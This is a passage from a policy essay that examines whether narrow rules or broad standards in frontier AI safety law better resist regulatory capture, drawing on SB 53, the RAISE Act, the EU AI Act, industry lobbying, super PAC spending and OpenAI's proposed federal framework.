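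Legislators can also refer to a technical standard and let engineers keep it current. If the law names a particular edition, the reference becomes outdated as fast as any other rule. If the law automatically adopts every future edition, a private committee can change companies' legal duties without a vote by the legislature, which some American courts do not allow. The EU partly avoids this problem by making its standards optional, but those standards have still been delayed. SB 53 also refers to national and international standards, but it only requires developers to describe how they approach them.

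None of these methods can update a duty before somebody notices that it needs updating. California officials learned about the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI announced it. Even a regulator with the power to rewrite the definition of an incident would have depended on that announcement, unless the old definition already required the company to report near misses. So a legislature that expects its safety rules to need frequent revision has good reason to write the reporting duty broadly from the start, even if it keeps the rest of the law narrow.

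## Which form better resists capture by industry?

Whoever writes or updates an AI safety law needs information that only AI companies have, and those companies care a great deal about the result. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own regulation for its benefit and at the public's expense. The best-known version of the idea comes from George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, who argued in a 1971 article that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

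In Stigler's account, as summarised by ProMarket (2021), a small group of producers organises more easily than a mass of consumers. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $20 million each and be worth $2 to each of 100 million people. The rule's total benefit would be twice its cost, but each company would have enough at stake to hire lobbyists, while few people would write to a legislator over $2.

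Frontier AI meets all three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists as making capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few companies.

### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture far too readily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the federal law regulating railroads. Olney expected the commission that enforced the law to side with the railroads more as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it proves only that Olney predicted capture.

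Carpenter and Moss also reject the shortcut of looking at who gained. An industry can benefit from a law by accident, or because a law that serves the public happens to suit it too. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that other people could dispute.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted with that intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

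They also distinguish weak from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely.

Capture is hard to prove by this test even for SB 53, whose late amendments mostly favoured companies. Narrowing the duty to report stolen model weights arguably moved the law away from the public interest, but nobody has said publicly who asked for the change, so evidence for the third part of the test is missing. The evidence is better for the amendment that let companies describe their safety frameworks in less detail, since business groups thanked Senator Wiener for it, though he may have had other reasons for making the change. If this was capture, it was probably weak, since Californians learn more about frontier models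 with SB 53 than they would without it.

### What policy experts reported

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

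| Channel | Interviews that raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | A company publishes its own safety policy, and officials take it as their starting point |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Influence through universities | 10 | Research funding, or access to computing power that universities lack |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained a model |
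| Status | 7 | Officials defer to well-known executives |
| Influence through the media | 7 | Coverage that favours the industry's view |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, but most worried that industry influence could lead to weak regulation or none. Stigler's followers usually worry about the opposite, that an established company will welcome strict rules because they keep competitors out. Only three interviews touched on competition, and in one an economist dismissed the idea that regulation could add much of a barrier to entry when a training run costs a billion dollars.

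The study is small, with only 17 interviews, and Wei and colleagues contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The counts measure how many experts mentioned a channel, which is weak evidence of how well it works. The interviews took place before any American state had passed a frontier AI law, so the experts were mostly predicting. The study's definition of capture is also looser than Carpenter and Moss's, because it requires a bad outcome caused by industry influence but no separate proof of intent.

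A newer study has a similar weakness. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They say they did not try to measure how much capture there is, and their count also depends on what journalists choose to cover.

### Influence before a law passes

Companies have most to gain from changing a narrow rule before it passes, because its numbers and definitions determine who must do what. For example, a single edit raised SB 53's revenue threshold fivefold and freed every developer with revenue between the old and new figures from the heavier duties. Few voters will hear about a change like that. The more thresholds, deadlines and exemptions a bill contains, the more opportunities lobbyists have to seek such changes.

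The same thing happened in Europe. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described industry attempts to raise the AI Act's compute threshold so that the Act covered fewer models, and to define its open-source exemption very broadly. Two others separately mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who co-founded the AI developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

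Opponents can also attack a broad standard before it passes, but it is harder to do so quietly. "Reasonable care" has no numerical threshold to raise, so lobbyists have to get the wording weakened or the whole duty removed. The RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing dangerous models this way, despite press coverage. Every American broad standard compared earlier was vetoed, repealed or replaced, so a standard may well attract more opposition at this stage than a rule does.

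Campaign money is another way to influence legislators before they write anything. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs that aim to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who promote them. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

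The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in New York in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for that race, about two-fifths of what the two networks spent on all primaries.

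Bores lost to another Democrat who also campaigned on AI safety, so the money spent against him did not win the seat for an opponent of regulation. His supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. AI super PACs spent $79 million in 68 congressional races over the whole election, and most of the Republicans they backed lost. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the direct spending up to late October went to contested general election races.

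These results are poor evidence that AI companies can buy legislation, but the spending may have had an effect that election results don't show. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it could bring $8 million of hostile advertising, and few legislators have an ally with $15 million to spend. Some may write a milder bill or pick another subject. That pressure applies to any AI bill, whether it contains rules or standards.

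Advocates of regulation sometimes overstate industry's role in weakening legislation. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act and then removed it after negotiations with "heavy industry influence", but the requirement was already gone from the bill that the legislature passed. Lobbyists may well have got it removed earlier, but showing that would require different evidence.

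### Influence after a standard passes

Once a narrow rule is law, companies have less influence over what it means. They can look for loopholes or lobby for lax enforcement, but neither changes the length of a 15-day deadline. A standard leaves much of what the law requires to be decided later, and companies can influence each decision.

American critics of regulation made this point about agencies long before AI. In 1975 Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, told a Senate hearing that regulators with broad discretion had generally used it "in favor of the people who they were supposed to regulate". He was talking about the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly where. Carpenter and Moss think the board is the American case that comes closest to passing their test, though they have doubts even here. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss 2012) quotes a similar conclusion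 from a report on food and drug regulation by associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader: "when the law allows administrative discretion, industry, not the consumer, benefits."

Broad standards are more open to capture partly because companies can afford to contest more decisions than consumer groups can. Suppose an agency decides 20 questions a year about what reasonable care requires, and a consumer group can afford expert evidence on four of them. Companies would be the only well-informed party on the other 16. If the legislature had settled the same questions in one bill, the group could have spent its whole budget on that bill. But an agency can reverse a bad interpretation the following year, while a bad threshold in a statute stays until the legislature passes another law.

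*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would face pressure from professions that AI threatens, such as law, teaching and medicine, as well as from AI companies. Under a vague duty to make models reasonably safe, a lawyers' association could argue, for instance, that no model that gives legal advice meets the standard.

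#### The EU's standards committee

How much influence companies get depends largely on who interprets the standard. In the EU, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is writing the overdue technical standards for high-risk systems. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the committee's membership. Of the 143 members the group identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, a combined 55 percent, according to Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. In questions to the European Commission (2025), the group put academics at 16 percent and civil society at 9 percent, or about 13 people.

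A majority of seats does not guarantee industry control, because formal approval depends on national delegations and companies' interests can differ. A manufacturer that buys AI, for example, may want stricter specifications than a company that sells it. But drafting takes years of meetings, and an expert on a company salary can attend more of them than a volunteer. Consultants' interests are especially hard to judge because outsiders may not know who their clients are. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the European Commission answered that the responsible department held no documents listing them.

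Companies with a stake in the outcome also complain. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) found that influence in standards committees is unbalanced and warned that the finished specifications could keep start-ups out of the market. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so he is hardly neutral, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the power of large American firms.

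#### The Code of Practice and companies' own frameworks

Model developers had better access to the drafters of the Code of Practice than most other participants, because the Commission held separate workshops where they met the independent experts who chaired the work. Birhane and colleagues write that each stage diluted the Code until protections for human rights became optional.

That criticism is fair for one part of the Code, but the final text still allows a release to be stopped and sets strict deadlines for reporting incidents. The separate workshops also had a legitimate purpose, because only developers could tell the drafters which tests were practical. Without a record of who proposed each change, outsiders can't tell how much developers weakened the text.

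Under SB 53 and its successors, a company can shape its own obligations without lobbying, because it writes the framework that it must then follow. In early 2024, when these frameworks were still voluntary, some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried that the frameworks were setting the agenda for regulation. CSIS found that the strictest state bills had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies therefore largely decided what the first laws would demand of them. Copying existing practice doesn't prove capture, since it is a sensible place to start when nobody knows the best method.

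#### Comparing the decision-makers

| Who decides what the law requires | How a company can influence the decision | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| A legislature, in a narrow rule | Lobbying and campaign money | Every version of the bill, but often not who asked for a change |
| A court, applying a standard | Settling the cases it expects to lose | Judgments, but often not settlements |
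| An agency, in regulations or guidance | Evidence, meetings and offers of future jobs | Drafts and comments, if the law requires consultation |
| A standards body | Paying experts to take part for years | Drafts at certain stages |
| The company itself, in a safety framework | Writing the text | The published version, with redactions |

Courts are harder to lobby than the other bodies in the table. A judge doesn't accept private meetings with one side or hope for a job with the defendant. A company that expects many lawsuits can still settle the cases it is likely to lose and fight the ones it is likely to win, so that most rulings favor it, but that takes much longer than editing a bill.

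A narrow rule resists capture better than a standard that the companies interpret themselves, as long as the rule was worth having when it passed. If courts interpret the standard, the comparison is much closer, and either form could resist capture better. Much of the usual argument about rules and standards assumes that the same people would interpret every standard. A rule that industry weakened before it passed may be worse than a vague duty, because a company can cite its compliance when something goes wrong.

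### OpenAI's plan for a federal law

In June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal that contains both kinds of risk. The company's announcement, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), calls for a national framework based on the state frontier laws. Khan (2026) reviews the full text clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology.

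OpenAI wants Congress to write the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt state laws on the same risks. It calls this "reverse federalism". It also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, to test the most capable ones before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the company could release the model without penalty.

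The plan would fix the disclosure rules of 2025 and 2026 in federal law and stop states from adding to them. California could no longer adopt most of what its November report recommended, such as emergency shutdown orders for frontier models. OpenAI describes the state laws as a foundation and not an "endpoint", but Khan points out that the blueprint spells out preemption far more fully than the tests and definitions meant to replace state law. If Congress passed the plan in 2027 and CAISI needed two years to develop its methods, states would lose their powers two years before the new federal evaluations were ready.

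Other parts of the blueprint depend on a standard. Companies would have to evaluate and reduce "severe risk", which the blueprint doesn't define. CAISI would work with developers, partly using their data, to decide how to measure some of the most serious risks, including AI that speeds up its own development. Khan thinks this gives the companies more lasting influence than the statute would, because whoever designs the measurement determines what counts as dangerous. For example, a test triggered only when AI does 95 percent of a laboratory's research would rarely restrict developers.

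In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that companies that volunteered for federal reviews should get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security (Insurance Journal, 2025). By June 2026, the reviews were to be compulsory, and the company opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability. It had moved a long way towards stricter regulation but still wanted preemption.

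A month later, OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) urged states to pass laws in the meantime that "mirror one another" and warned against "policy creep". Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, also argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. There is a reasonable case for that, since the federal government has classified information about weapons and expertise that no state could easily match. That arrangement would also leave OpenAI with a single regulator, which has no power to stop a release.

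None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's test, because Congress has not adopted the plan. OpenAI is also not alone in wanting a national law. The stronger worry is what Congress might trade away. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed by then. But he thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

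The companies also disagree with one another, and industry as a whole could not dictate policy without first agreeing on one. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a plan under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Khan compares the plan to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft.

### Why would a company support regulation?

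OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, even though it requires yearly audits. One possible explanation, based on Stigler's theory, is that large companies accept costly rules because smaller rivals can't afford them.

Regulation has favored large firms in other industries. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from Sam Peltzman, an economist who reassessed Stigler's theory. Large drug companies can bear the cost of American drug trials more easily than small innovators can, and many smaller banks closed after the financial reforms of 2010. Peltzman accepts that such rules may still benefit the public on balance, so an advantage for large firms does not by itself prove capture.

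The Illinois law doesn't fit well with the theory that regulation hurts small rivals most, because it exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. If an audit costs $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay 1 percent of it, and one with $10 billion would pay 0.05 percent. The audit could still discourage a start-up that is about to cross the threshold, though $5 million is a minor expense for a company that trains frontier models.

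A simpler explanation is that an audit against a company's own framework required little that the companies weren't willing to do. A former congressional staffer made a similar point to Wei and colleagues, saying he or she thought large companies might want their existing practices written into law so that competitors had to match them. OpenAI also had federal legislation in mind. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators in April that aligned state laws could help create a "de facto national direction of travel", as Dougherty reported. OpenAI had also backed a separate Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, which suggests that it was much less concerned about audits than about lawsuits.

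The companies may also have meant what they said. People who work on dangerous capabilities every day have good reason to fear them, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought some companies sincerely put public health and safety first. Such a company could still prefer the version of a law that burdens it least. Legislators can ask whether the bill would be worth passing even if the company had opposed it, without settling which motive is stronger. SB 315 probably would be, because it gives officials a yearly account of broken promises that they would otherwise struggle to get.

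### Safeguards

Capture is easier to prove, and riskier to attempt, if people can see who asked for what. European standards bodies hold a public enquiry at which anyone in a member country can comment on a draft, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. But another issue of the newsletter says the committee's ongoing projects are confidential, so critics may first see a text after the main choices are settled. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November on a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

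American bills are public at every stage, but requests to amend them often aren't. A legislature could publish each written request next to the resulting amendment. Doing this for SB 53 would have answered most of the open questions about it. The record would never be complete, though, because lobbyists would respond by making more of their requests by telephone.

The European committee has about 13 civil society members, or two or three for each of its five working groups if they divided themselves evenly. Inviting more of them will achieve little unless somebody pays for their time. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI expertise outside industry and better access to policymaking for civil society. However, whoever hands out the grants can favour critics whose views suit them.

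Under the Illinois law, as Levi and colleagues describe, each developer hires its own independent auditor, and OpenAI's blueprint has the same arrangement. Khan suggests making auditors less dependent on their clients by rotating them or having someone else choose them, and more basically asks why private firms should do the job at all. Governments usually rely on private assessors when there are too many companies to check, but there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team could assess all of them. Unlike a private auditor chosen at random, however, that team would answer to an administration that might be friendly to the industry.

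A regulator with technical staff who can run their own tests depends less on what companies choose to tell it. Seven European Commission officials observe the European standards committee but do not vote or help with drafting, and about a dozen people reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025. The Commission can refuse to endorse a finished standard, which limits what companies can gain by dominating the committee. But the value of that power depends on how good the reviewers are, and a refusal would further delay standards that are already late.

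The people best qualified for such jobs often come from AI companies and may go back to them. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the predecessor's first director, joined Anthropic the following year. Cuéllar, who helped lead the California report behind SB 53, has also joined Anthropic. Wei and colleagues mention a senior aide to Senator Chuck Schumer who left for Microsoft. None of these moves is evidence that anyone changed a policy to favor a company, and governments would know much less about AI without such people.

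The temptation is greater under a standard, since a company will pay well for someone who knows how an agency reads a vague duty and has friends there, but doesn't need a former official to explain a 15-day deadline. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint proposes temporary tours of duty in government without any rules on conflicts of interest. The usual remedies are to keep officials out of decisions about former employers and make them wait before joining a company they regulated. A long wait would deter some of the experts the agency most needs, unless it paid them enough to compensate. Khan doubts that CAISI could compete with the companies on pay even with about $100 million a year.
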